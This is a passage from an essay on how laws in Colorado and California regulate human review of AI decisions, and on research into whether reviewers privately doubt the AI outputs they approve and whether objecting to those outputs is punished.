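Colorado instead starts by presuming that the AI influenced the decision. Its law on automated decisions, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers tools that materially influence important decisions about people in fields such as employment, lending and housing. The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026, and Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The rules presume that a tool influenced a decision if it produced a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision.

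The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the AI's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews candidates, reads their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer would have no such evidence if the manager simply hired the candidate at the top of the list.

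Employers can also point to decisions that went against the AI's output, which show that the reviewers who made them were able to overrule it. But the number of overrides would be a bad target, because an employer could meet it by recording a few harmless disagreements or by pushing managers to override good recommendations. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study overrode good recommendations even without such pressure.

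If the rebuttal succeeds, the law's duties don't apply. Otherwise, a person who gets an adverse decision can ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the statute requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence, understands the system's limits and doesn't default to its output. Staney reports that the company has 45 days to finish the review and that AI may not assist. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also specify when a company may refuse a request for review.

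Nobody yet knows how strictly Colorado will enforce any of this. In early December 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and operative from 1 July 2027, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers (signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer who relies *primarily* on such a system must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system,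 the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the output.

The reviewer's conclusion is therefore binding, which is much stronger than an override that a manager can ignore. But the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. If a warehouse's software wrongly records a worker as idle and recommends dismissal, a reviewer who checks the idle-time records will find that they support the recommendation. Counting them as confirmation would be the double counting that Amin and colleagues warn about. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The signed law omits those words, although it lets the reviewer use other sources, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

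The employer must also tell the worker in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. This notice can reassure the worker even if the review took only ten seconds. The law protects employees from retaliation for using their rights under it or helping to enforce it, but it doesn't expressly mention reviewers who refuse to corroborate an output.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a real check takes an hour and costs the employer $60, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 12%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, so a blatant or repeated violation could cost far more.

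### The case for mandates

Defenders of these laws can reply that a rule does more for the people inside an organisation than Meyer and Rowan's theory implies. A reviewer who thinks an output is wrong can normally only try to persuade a manager. Under SB 947, the reviewer can also point out that using the output would be illegal. Even a reviewer hired for appearances could do this.

Businesses' complaints also suggest that the mandates require more than a signature. In a comment letter on Colorado's draft rules, AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, argued that human review with qualified staff, training, access to primary evidence and proper records "cannot responsibly be created in a matter of weeks". It asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated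 Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months. Both groups had an interest in delay and may have exaggerated the difficulty. Still, lenders wouldn't need a year if they already had such reviewers or if the rules required only a signature.

Mandates can also create evidence where none existed. Staney, after 20 years in recruiting, couldn't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had chosen a candidate, because companies recorded only how fast recruiters worked. An employer who wants to rebut Colorado's presumption has to start recording what the decision-maker read and how long they had. Regulators could then compare the hours worked with the number of cases to check whether the reviews were physically possible.

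Meyer and Rowan's followers would expect companies to turn the new records into a ceremony too. Reviewers could paste in standard reasons, or leave a file open for five minutes while doing something else. How far this goes probably depends on whether a regulator only collects the records or compares them with the decisions.

### Paperwork or power

If mandates mainly produce paperwork, companies will write more policies and review notes once the rules apply, but just as many wrong decisions will take effect. If mandates give reviewers real authority, reviewers should get more time per case, staffing should rise with the volume of outputs, and independent rechecks should find fewer wrong decisions that took effect.

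The laws in Colorado and California will make some of this measurable, because large employers use the same tools in states without such rules. Researchers could recheck samples of decisions in both groups of states, before and after the laws take effect. They would have to allow for companies that stop using AI scores in response, since this could reduce errors without giving any reviewer more power. Audits that plant known errors would test the reviewers more directly.

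An auditor can also learn from following up the outputs that reviewers rejected. If the rejected letters went out anyway, or supervisors routinely reversed the rejections without new evidence, the reviewers had no real power, whatever the paperwork showed. If the rejections held, the reviewers could have stopped the other wrong letters too. To explain why they didn't, the auditor would need to know how much time the reviewers had and what they privately thought of the letters they approved.

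## Do reviewers privately disagree with what they approve?

To tell the explanations apart, the benefits office would have to ask its reviewers what they privately thought of the incorrect letters they approved, but the reviewers may have reasons not to say.

Whether a reviewer seems to be hiding a doubt can depend on how the researcher words the question. Reviewers can take the AI's answer into account when asked "Is this refusal correct?", but they have to set it aside when asked "Would you have refused this claim if you had seen only the file?" A reviewer who sensibly defers to a better AI may think the refusal is probably correct and still say they would have granted the claim themselves. A researcher who asked only the second question would wrongly count that reviewer as hiding a doubt.

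The explanations make different predictions about what a reviewer who approved a wrong refusal would say about it in private, and about whether the reviewer would have objected if nobody in the office could see the verdict.

| Why the reviewer approved | "Is the refusal correct?" | "Would you have refused from the file alone?" | More likely to object unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt hidden under pressure | No | No | Yes |
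| Doubt never formed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deferring reasonable | Probably | No | No |
| No power to change anything | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

### How to detect a hidden doubt

The most direct way to find out is to ask reviewers for a verdict in front of others, then ask for their opinion in private and see whether the answers differ and in which direction. The psychologist Solomon Asch made the public part of this method famous in the 1950s by asking participants to judge the length of a line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. But people like to be consistent, so a reviewer who has just approved an AI-written letter may stand by it in private too. Reviewers also have to believe that their answers will stay private, which is harder if their manager invited the researcher.

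Researchers can instead vary who sees the choice, so that reviewers don't have to admit to approving drafts they doubted. They might tell a random half of the reviewers that their supervisor will see each verdict, and the other half that nobody in the office will. If the unobserved reviewers override more wrong drafts, the audience was suppressing objections. However, this comparison measures only the net effect of the audience. Suppose that, among 100 reviewers of the same draft, an audience makes 15 approve it when they would privately reject it, and another 15 reject it when they would privately approve it. The override rate is then the same with and without the audience, although 30 people are misreporting their views.

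A list experiment lets people admit something without revealing who admitted it. Suppose 200 reviewers receive four harmless statements about the past month, such as "I worked through a lunch break" and "I phoned a claimant", and report only how many are true. Another 200, chosen at random, receive the same four statements and a fifth: "I approved an AI draft that I thought was wrong." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, the fifth statement accounts for the difference of 0.3, which implies that 30% of reviewers approved at least one draft they thought was wrong.

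This privacy makes the estimate very imprecise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Cutting the margin to five points would take 16 times as many people, or 3,200 in each group. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they count the others. A reviewer for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which gives them away, so the harmless statements should include some that are rarely true.

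Even if the 30% estimate were precise, reviewers might have admitted these approvals to anyone who asked, so it wouldn't show that they were keeping them secret. The researcher could check by directly asking the reviewers who had the short list. If only 12% said yes, the 18-point gap would suggest secrecy, but with groups of 200 it could still be due to chance.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

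A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading of an ambiguous scan may not have been able to tell it was wrong. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, largely ruled this out by using image-classification tasks that people could do perfectly without help. In four studies, they gave AI recommendations to 1,445 crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. Substantial percentages of the workers followed wrong recommendations.

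An earlier version of the work, Liel and Zalmanson's *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), covered three studies with 1,085 people. Workers followed the wrong advice in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and did so more often when it seemed to come from an algorithm than when the same advice seemed to come from people.

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people go along with others because they trust their judgement, from normative conformity, in which they do so to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, reviews earlier research and describes the evidence on whether machines can exert normative pressure as mixed. In simple visual tasks, for example, people have conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to other people, whereas Liel and Zalmanson found that people conformed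 more to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people.

Liel and Zalmanson argue that algorithms can exert normative pressure because workplaces treat them as legitimate authorities. They measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI and found that this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the workers' overreliance. This suggests that some people follow an AI they don't believe, but the evidence is indirect. Workers may feel uneasy because they suspect they have misread the picture, which is self-doubt rather than social pressure. Crowd workers may also guess that the customer will check their answers against the AI's before paying, in which case they would be hiding their disagreement from the customer without feeling any pressure from the AI.

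Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. This fits the earlier argument that it is harder to explain why people would hide disagreement when they care about the outcome and can change it. But people may also look more carefully when more depends on the answer, so the finding doesn't show whether workers who conformed were hiding disagreement or not looking carefully.

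### Speaking to a group and writing alone

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) directly compared public and private answers. The researchers gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. On 12 of them, most participants first heard answers the researchers had chosen to contradict common moral views.

For one group, the answers came from six actors posing as participants in a video call. The real participant always spoke third from last, after four of the actors had agreed with one another. Two other groups believed they were hearing an AI system, but a human assistant was playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two justifying each answer. A control group heard no answers. Participants in the other three groups said their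 answer aloud and then entered it on an individual form.

Spoken answers differed from written ones 56% of the time in the group with human actors, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that gave bare answers. One participant who heard the bare answers explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

The bare answers had little influence, so those participants had little disagreement to hide. The results for the AI that gave reasons are more informative. By the researchers' measure, it influenced people about as much as the human majority did, yet the participants' written answers matched what they had said. Venerina and colleagues conclude that these participants had changed their minds. They may have, at least for the moment, but they wrote their answers during the same session and may have wanted to be consistent.

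The comparison of influence is less secure than the gap between speech and writing. The researchers designed the scripted answers to oppose the control group's, yet they scored participants as more conformist the closer their answers were to ones derived from the control group. Each group also had only about 40 people.

On questionnaires, the participants who contradicted themselves didn't report significantly more distress or mental effort than the others. Negative mood rose by similar amounts in every group, including the control group. But in interviews, some participants who had faced the actors described anxiety and fear of "social punishment". A staff survey about stress would therefore be a poor way to look for hidden disagreement.

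A reviewer at work usually judges output from an AI, but a supervisor or colleagues may see the verdict. Venerina and colleagues didn't test this combination. Their results suggest that people have little reason to hide a doubt from the AI, and that whether they hide it would depend on what the people around them want. This is compatible with Liel and Zalmanson's argument, since the AI in the Moscow laboratory had no standing in anyone's workplace.

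Some reviewers will also face several AI systems that agree, for instance when one drafts a letter and another checks it. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three AI agents and report their opinions and confidence at five points. They wanted to separate compliance (going along outwardly) from conversion (a real change of mind). When all three agents opposed a participant, opinions moved most on factual questions and hardly at all on questions of value. A single agent that kept dissenting had less effect at first, but there were signs that it led some people to reconsider later.

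Lee and Lee relied on participants' own accounts of whether they had merely complied, which people can misreport. Their result on values is also hard to reconcile with the Moscow experiment, in which an AI that gave reasons shifted moral judgements. The evidence is more consistent on factual questions, which make up most of a reviewer's work. It suggests that a reviewer who rightly doubts an output could stop doubting it when several AI systems agree on it.

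### Pretending to be independent

Reviewers may pretend to agree with an AI, but people in Almog's experiment on the freelance platform Upwork did the opposite. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American workers, one of whom later withdrew their data, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. They chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. The AI was right 85% of the time, compared with about 55% for the workers' first answers, and no worker was more accurate than the AI.

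An HR specialist would score the workers, and 30% of them would be offered the chance to repeat the job at twice the pay. The specialist saw only final accuracy for a random third of the workers, and for the rest also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same task.

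| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. Their extra refusals of the AI's advice were about as good as random ones. When Almog simulated cancelling a random 14% of switches by workers whose switching was hidden, those workers' average gain from the advice fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points that the visible workers had gained.

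Workers were most likely hiding their trust in the AI. They kept answers they would have abandoned in private, which made them less accurate even though the specialist was supposed to reward accuracy. Kuran's theory covers this case as well as the more familiar one, since it requires only that people adjust what they express to suit an audience.

Almog also found that workers feared AI use would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. Workers could choose whether their employer's public feedback would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When they believed the feedback would mention their AI use, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% when it wouldn't. Their fear had some basis. When rehired workers scored one another's profiles, they penalised adopting three AI recommendations slightly more than giving one wrong answer, even though they were paid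 more for identifying the most accurate people. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record didn't change their behaviour.

If reviewers behave like these freelancers, an override log includes some objections that the reviewers didn't believe and omits others that they did. A reviewer may occasionally change a sound draft to show that they are paying attention. But the freelancers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so the specialist could see them change their minds. A reviewer who starts with a finished draft has no earlier answer on record to compare with the final one. The reviewer's audience may also want something different. The freelancers feared looking dependent on the AI, whereas a reviewer whose manager has promised savings from a new tool may fear looking obstructive.

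### A system that staff disliked and rarely overrode

The profiling system that Polish job centres used for the unemployed from 2014 to 2019 offers a rare chance to compare recorded verdicts with staff opinion in a real workplace. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, about a third of unemployed people ended up in the lowest group, which excluded them from most forms of help, and they could not appeal.

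Counsellors overrode fewer than 1 in 100 profiling results. Yet in a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change.

The software discouraged counsellors from overriding it. They had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the screen displayed a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

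Workload figures support the point about time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. At the recorded override rate of 0.58%, a counsellor who profiled all 234 once would have changed one or two results.

Some of this looks like concealment under pressure, but the 44% can't measure it, because it counts offices rather than counsellors and concerns the usefulness of the whole system. A counsellor could think profiling was a waste of time and still agree that a particular person had been put in the right group. Some staff liked the results. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the lowest group was "a big plus", because she no longer had to spend time on people who might not want a job.

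Counsellors could also settle a result in advance by choosing which answers to record. One practice was to make sure homeless people ended up in the lowest group, whatever their automated score would have been. A counsellor who did this privately agreed with the result they approved. Their intervention didn't protect homeless people, since the lowest group received the least help.

AlgorithmWatch found that the computer effectively decided in many local offices, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people over-rely on machines, and identifies four other influences on oversight in Poland: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The local differences support this argument, because automation bias alone is unlikely to explain why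 some offices relied on the same software more than others.

The Polish evidence shows that staff can openly criticise a system and still rarely override it. Their criticism appeared in the government's own evaluation. It is unknown how often counsellors accepted a particular person's result while believing it was wrong. The system was also a fixed scoring formula whose rules campaigners eventually published, so staff may have found it easier to criticise than a modern AI model.

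### Surveys of silence about AI

More recent surveys ask workers about AI directly, though seldom about approving its outputs. The closest is a 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased outputs at work. Three in ten said they didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, because they feared retaliation.

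These answers suggest that fear of objecting to AI is fairly common. But whether employees feel safe reporting a problem may not predict whether they report it. Reporting harmful AI behaviour to the company is also a bigger step than correcting one draft, and Milliken and colleagues' interviews suggest that people find the bigger step harder.

The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) sponsored a much larger survey on silence in healthcare, of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators. According to AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), 22% saw outright mistakes in patient care at least weekly. Of those who witnessed mistakes, 53% confronted the person directly and fully expressed their concerns. Among all respondents, 32% said they spoke up about potentially harmful conduct by colleagues, compared with 10% in a similar survey in 2005.

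This is evidence about silence towards colleagues. The study didn't measure whether nurses hide doubts about AI outputs, and telling a colleague about their mistake is probably harder than rejecting a computer's suggestion. Its only link to AI is that the most candid teams were more likely to adopt new technology and practices. Candour may make teams adaptable, or well-run hospitals may encourage both. The co-sponsor, Crucial Learning, sells training in difficult conversations, so it had an interest in showing that candour is beneficial. Still, the correlation gives managers some reason not to treat every objection to an AI tool as resistance to technology.

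Other surveys show workers hiding things about AI that have little to do with doubting its outputs. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 working American adults for the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, and the share who admitted pretending in a meeting to know about AI fell from 45.2% to 28.3%. The trade publication UNLEASH (2026) cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 57% of employees concealed their AI use and 66% had relied on outputs without properly checking their accuracy. Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds* reports that some employees also pretend to use AI systems they avoid.

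So workers feign both more and less reliance on AI than they have, presumably depending on what they think their employer wants. A survey that asks about such behaviour can count only the people who admit it. Almog cites research by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. The fall in WalkMe's figures could therefore mean that fewer workers are pretending, or that fewer are willing to admit it.

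Reviewers may also stay silent because they agree with the AI. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence*, propose that people contribute less to a team discussion once AI output enters it. Their suggested causes include fear of being judged, an existing climate of silence, and "cognitive congruence", which seems to mean that a person's thinking already matches the AI's. A quiet meeting, like a log full of approvals, therefore doesn't show whether reviewers privately disagree.

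### The experiment nobody has run

No study has compared professional reviewers' private beliefs about particular AI outputs with the verdicts they record at work. Nobody has randomly varied whether their supervisors can see their overrides, or run a list experiment with them. Half of the participants in the heart-sound trial gave their own answers first, but no employer was watching them. The share of bad approvals that reviewers privately doubted could therefore be a few per cent or more than half.

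A fairly simple experiment could test whether reviewers privately disagree with what they approve. Researchers could place seeded errors, which are outputs they know to be wrong, among the real ones in an insurer's or benefits office's queue. They would randomly choose which reviewers' verdicts a supervisor could see. Afterwards they would privately ask each reviewer whether selected outputs were correct, paying for accurate answers, and what the reviewer would have decided from the file alone. Including some correct outputs would show whether knowing a supervisor could see their verdicts also led reviewers to raise objections they didn't believe.

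Suppose that reviewers catch 20% of seeded errors when the supervisor can see their verdicts and 30% when nobody can. The researchers would need verdicts on about 290 seeded errors in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. They would need more if each reviewer judged several errors, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar. A large insurer could supply that many verdicts in a few weeks.

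Getting permission would be harder. The employer would have to let known errors into the queue, stop them before they reached anyone, and withhold some verdicts from supervisors who normally see them. Reviewers would have to trust that their answers would stay private, even though admitting to a knowingly false approval could expose some of them to legal liability. Those who most often approve outputs they believe are wrong would have the most reason to decline, so even a well-run experiment might underestimate how common such approvals are.

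## Are objections punished, and does that change decisions?

Reviewers who hide a doubt presumably expect that voicing it would hurt them more than approving. Researchers have mostly studied the penalties indirectly, by asking mock jurors and survey respondents whom they would blame after an error. There is less evidence on whether decision-makers act on the blame they expect, and the most useful comes from bail hearings in Kentucky.

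### When objecting pays

Suppose a reviewer cares only about staying out of trouble. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's output is wrong, *A* the penalty for approving an output that is wrong, *B* the penalty for objecting to one that is right, and *T* the cost of the time an objection takes. The reviewer objects only when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B* + *T*

In the thousand cases used earlier to defend deference, the AI was wrong in 17% of the outputs the reviewer doubted. At that rate, the penalty for approving an error must be nearly five times the penalty for a needless objection before the reviewer is better off objecting, even if objecting takes no time. If every objection takes five minutes to write up, and a needless one also causes trouble equivalent to ten minutes of work, the penalty for approving an error must be equivalent to more than 78 minutes of work.

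When objecting takes no time, the reviewer objects whenever *p* is above *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

| Penalty for approving an error, compared with a needless objection | The reviewer objects if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| 20 times as large | 5% |
| 5 times as large | 17% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Half as large | 67% |

An office would want these penalties to be proportional to the harm each mistake does. Suppose sending a wrong refusal does 20 times as much harm as delaying a correct one, but the office punishes both mistakes equally. Its reviewers will then keep quiet when they think the chance of an error is between 5% and 50%, even though the office would benefit from their objections.

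Offices may also find the two mistakes at different rates. A supervisor can see a needless objection the same day, but an approved error is found only if someone appeals or complains. If only one approved error in 20 is ever found, a reviewer who worries only about getting caught will divide *A* by 20. At a 17% chance of error, the penalty on discovery would then have to be almost 100 times the penalty for a needless objection for that reviewer to object. Reviewers who mind an error even if nobody finds it will discount less.

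So far, objecting has been risky only when the reviewer turns out to be wrong. That can't explain why someone who is *certain* of an error would approve it, unless the time cost is very high. For that, the office has to punish correct objections too. Let *C* be the trouble that a correct objection causes the reviewer, such as an annoyed supervisor or a missed target. The condition becomes

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × *C* + *T*

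A reviewer who is certain of the error now objects only if *A* is greater than *C* + *T*. If objecting correctly would leave reviewers worse off than letting the error through, they won't object, however certain they are. The strongest version of the concealment theory therefore depends on *C*, but most of the research is about *A* and *B*.

### Overruling a correct warning

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) asked members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. One group of 652 adults judged a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and another group of 682 judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. Each participant received one of five versions of the case, assigned at random. One version left out AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some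 participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

For the brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that participants sided with the patient about 56% of the time when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. If participants were split evenly, each version had about 130 people, so the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is much harder to attribute to chance.

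Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, and participants learned what share of the AI's all-clears were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein reports that people who knew an AI could err were also more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it, and suspects that many people otherwise assume AI "gets everything perfect".

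Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Health* in which the same team varied how the radiologist had worked. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

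Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion, so participants were giving credit for the procedure. The 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, if the groups were equal in size. The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist who worked without AI in the earlier study. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but a visible independent reading may remove most of the extra blame for overruling the AI.

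Baird argues that these penalties discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients face unnecessary tests and worry as a result. But the penalties depend heavily on whether the radiologist doubts an alarm or an all-clear. Wrongly overruling an alarm means a missed bleed and perhaps a lawsuit, while wrongly accepting one means an unnecessary follow-up. The risks are reversed for an all-clear, where wrongly accepting it may lead to a lawsuit and wrongly overruling it leads only to a follow-up.

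Suppose, for illustration, that an unnecessary follow-up costs the radiologist 1, a lost lawsuit costs 100, and every missed bleed goes to trial. If jurors side with the patient 75% of the time, as they did when the radiologist had overruled an AI alarm, the radiologist would overrule an alarm only if more than 98.7% sure that it was false. At the 56% rate from the version without AI, the threshold would be 98.2%. For an all-clear, where jurors sided with the patient half the time, the radiologist would object if the chance of a bleed was above 2%. On these figures, the extra blame for contradicting an AI changes decisions very little. The fear of missing a bleed has a much larger effect, making radiologists quick to object to an all-clear and very slow to object to an alarm.

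The studies measured what participants thought after reading a short case. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. A radiologist's hospital and insurer may still use such results to estimate what a case is worth, so jurors' attitudes could influence radiologists indirectly. Neither experiment observed radiologists, so neither can show that legal risk makes them approve more alarms.

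### A judge and a drunk driver

The legal scholar Harry Surden has argued that judges have similar reasons to follow risk scores. If a defendant commits another crime after release, a judge who released them against a computer's advice will have to explain the score on file, while a judge who followed the advice can cite it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way and found no support for it.

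Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another crash and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had no advice. In others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison, so the judge had either followed or rejected the advice. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge. The first study combined two American samples of 923 and 1,842 people.

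The judge who agreed with the algorithm received about 9 points more blame on a 100-point scale than the judge who decided alone, but should have received less if Surden is right. The judge who rejected the algorithm's advice received about 6 points more than the one who decided alone, and the difference between agreeing and disagreeing wasn't statistically significant. Whether the advice came from a computer, a probation officer or both also made no significant difference. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but that didn't reduce the blame they gave the judge.

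In a repeat with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but smaller and no longer significant. The first study also found no effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge. Ozer and colleagues' data therefore give judges little reason to expect that following an algorithm will shield them from blame or that ignoring one will bring special punishment.

Respondents' comments in the second study help explain why judges were blamed for agreeing with the machine. Many stressed that judges should use their own judgement, and one wrote that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the effect of agreeing came from respondents' feeling that the judge should have relied less on the machine. They caution that this estimate isn't very robust, and the overall effect was too small to be statistically significant in that sample.

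Blame also varied with respondents' trust in experts, which the averages don't show. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least. For most of the sample, trust in experts was too low for the judge's disagreement to add any blame. But a reviewer at work isn't judged by a cross-section of the public. A manager who chose the AI tool probably trusts it more than most people do, and may therefore react to a failed override more like the respondents with high trust in experts.

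### Why jurors punished the radiologist but not the judge

The results most likely differ because the bleed was already on the scan when the radiologist looked at it, whereas the crash hadn't happened when the judge made the decision. Because the AI found the bleed, participants could conclude that it was visible and that a competent doctor should have seen it. An algorithm that recommended prison had only made a forecast, and a sensible judge could disagree with a forecast that later came true.

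If so, the penalty for a failed objection should be highest in work where someone can later check the answer against the evidence the reviewer had. A benefits reviewer who wrongly overrules an AI's finding that a document is missing is in a similar position to the radiologist, because anyone can check the file. A reviewer who overrules an AI's prediction that a claimant will soon find work is in a similar position to the judge, because the file can't settle whether the prediction was right.

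The questions also differed. The mock jurors had to reach a verdict for or against the radiologist, so a modest shift in attitude could change many of their verdicts. Ozer and colleagues' respondents chose a point on a scale, where the same shift might move the average only slightly. Sentencing is also a matter of discretion, so people may value an official's independence more there than in reading a scan.

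The gap may also be partly due to the age of the data, which Ozer and colleagues collected in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. People who now use AI every day may find it stranger that an official would ignore it, or they may have seen it make enough mistakes to sympathise with the official.

Bernstein and colleagues also used an AI in all four versions that included a second opinion, so their comparison can't show whether a human colleague's correct warning would have counted against the radiologist as much. Ozer and colleagues did include a human adviser and found no significant difference between the human and the AI. People may dislike it when someone dismisses good advice, whatever its source. Reviewers would then still have a reason to approve AI outputs, but the same reason would apply to advice from a human.

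### Blame for a shared mistake

Experiments suggest that when a reviewer approves an AI's error, people shift blame from the AI to the reviewer. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. The scenarios described a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without showing which member had caused it. The human's teammate was an AI for some participants and another person for others.

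Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human.

| Study, with participants imagining themselves in the team | Own responsibility, human teammate | Own responsibility, AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | 48.5 | 58.9 |
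| 4: discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 |

Nyilasy and colleagues had expected this, even though people usually try to avoid blame and many distrust AI. They argue that people see an AI as having less freedom to act because it works within limits set by others, which leaves the person as the one who could have questioned the result. The data supported this explanation better than two others they tested, a threat to participants' self-worth and beliefs about whether the AI has a mind.

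The finding fits Elish's moral crumple zone, but it also suggests that the person may accept the blame willingly. This blame raises *A*, the penalty for approving an error, in the inequality. If reviewers anticipate it, they have more reason to check and object. Ozer and colleagues found a slight increase in blame for the judge who agreed with the algorithm, which also suggests a higher *A*.

That makes it harder to claim that people generally punish those who object to AI and forgive those who go along with it. But the studies have important limits. The participants imagined the bank, had no job to lose, and didn't have to choose between approving and objecting. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't register their plans in advance. They also didn't include a case where a human wrongly overruled the AI, a risk that a reviewer has to weigh against the blame for approving.

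### Cover for judges in Kentucky

What people say about blame matters less if decision-makers ignore it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real decisions by Kentucky judges, who must set bail soon after an arrest. The judges already received a risk score for each defendant. The version in use from March 2011 ran from 0 to 24 points. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, it classed 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

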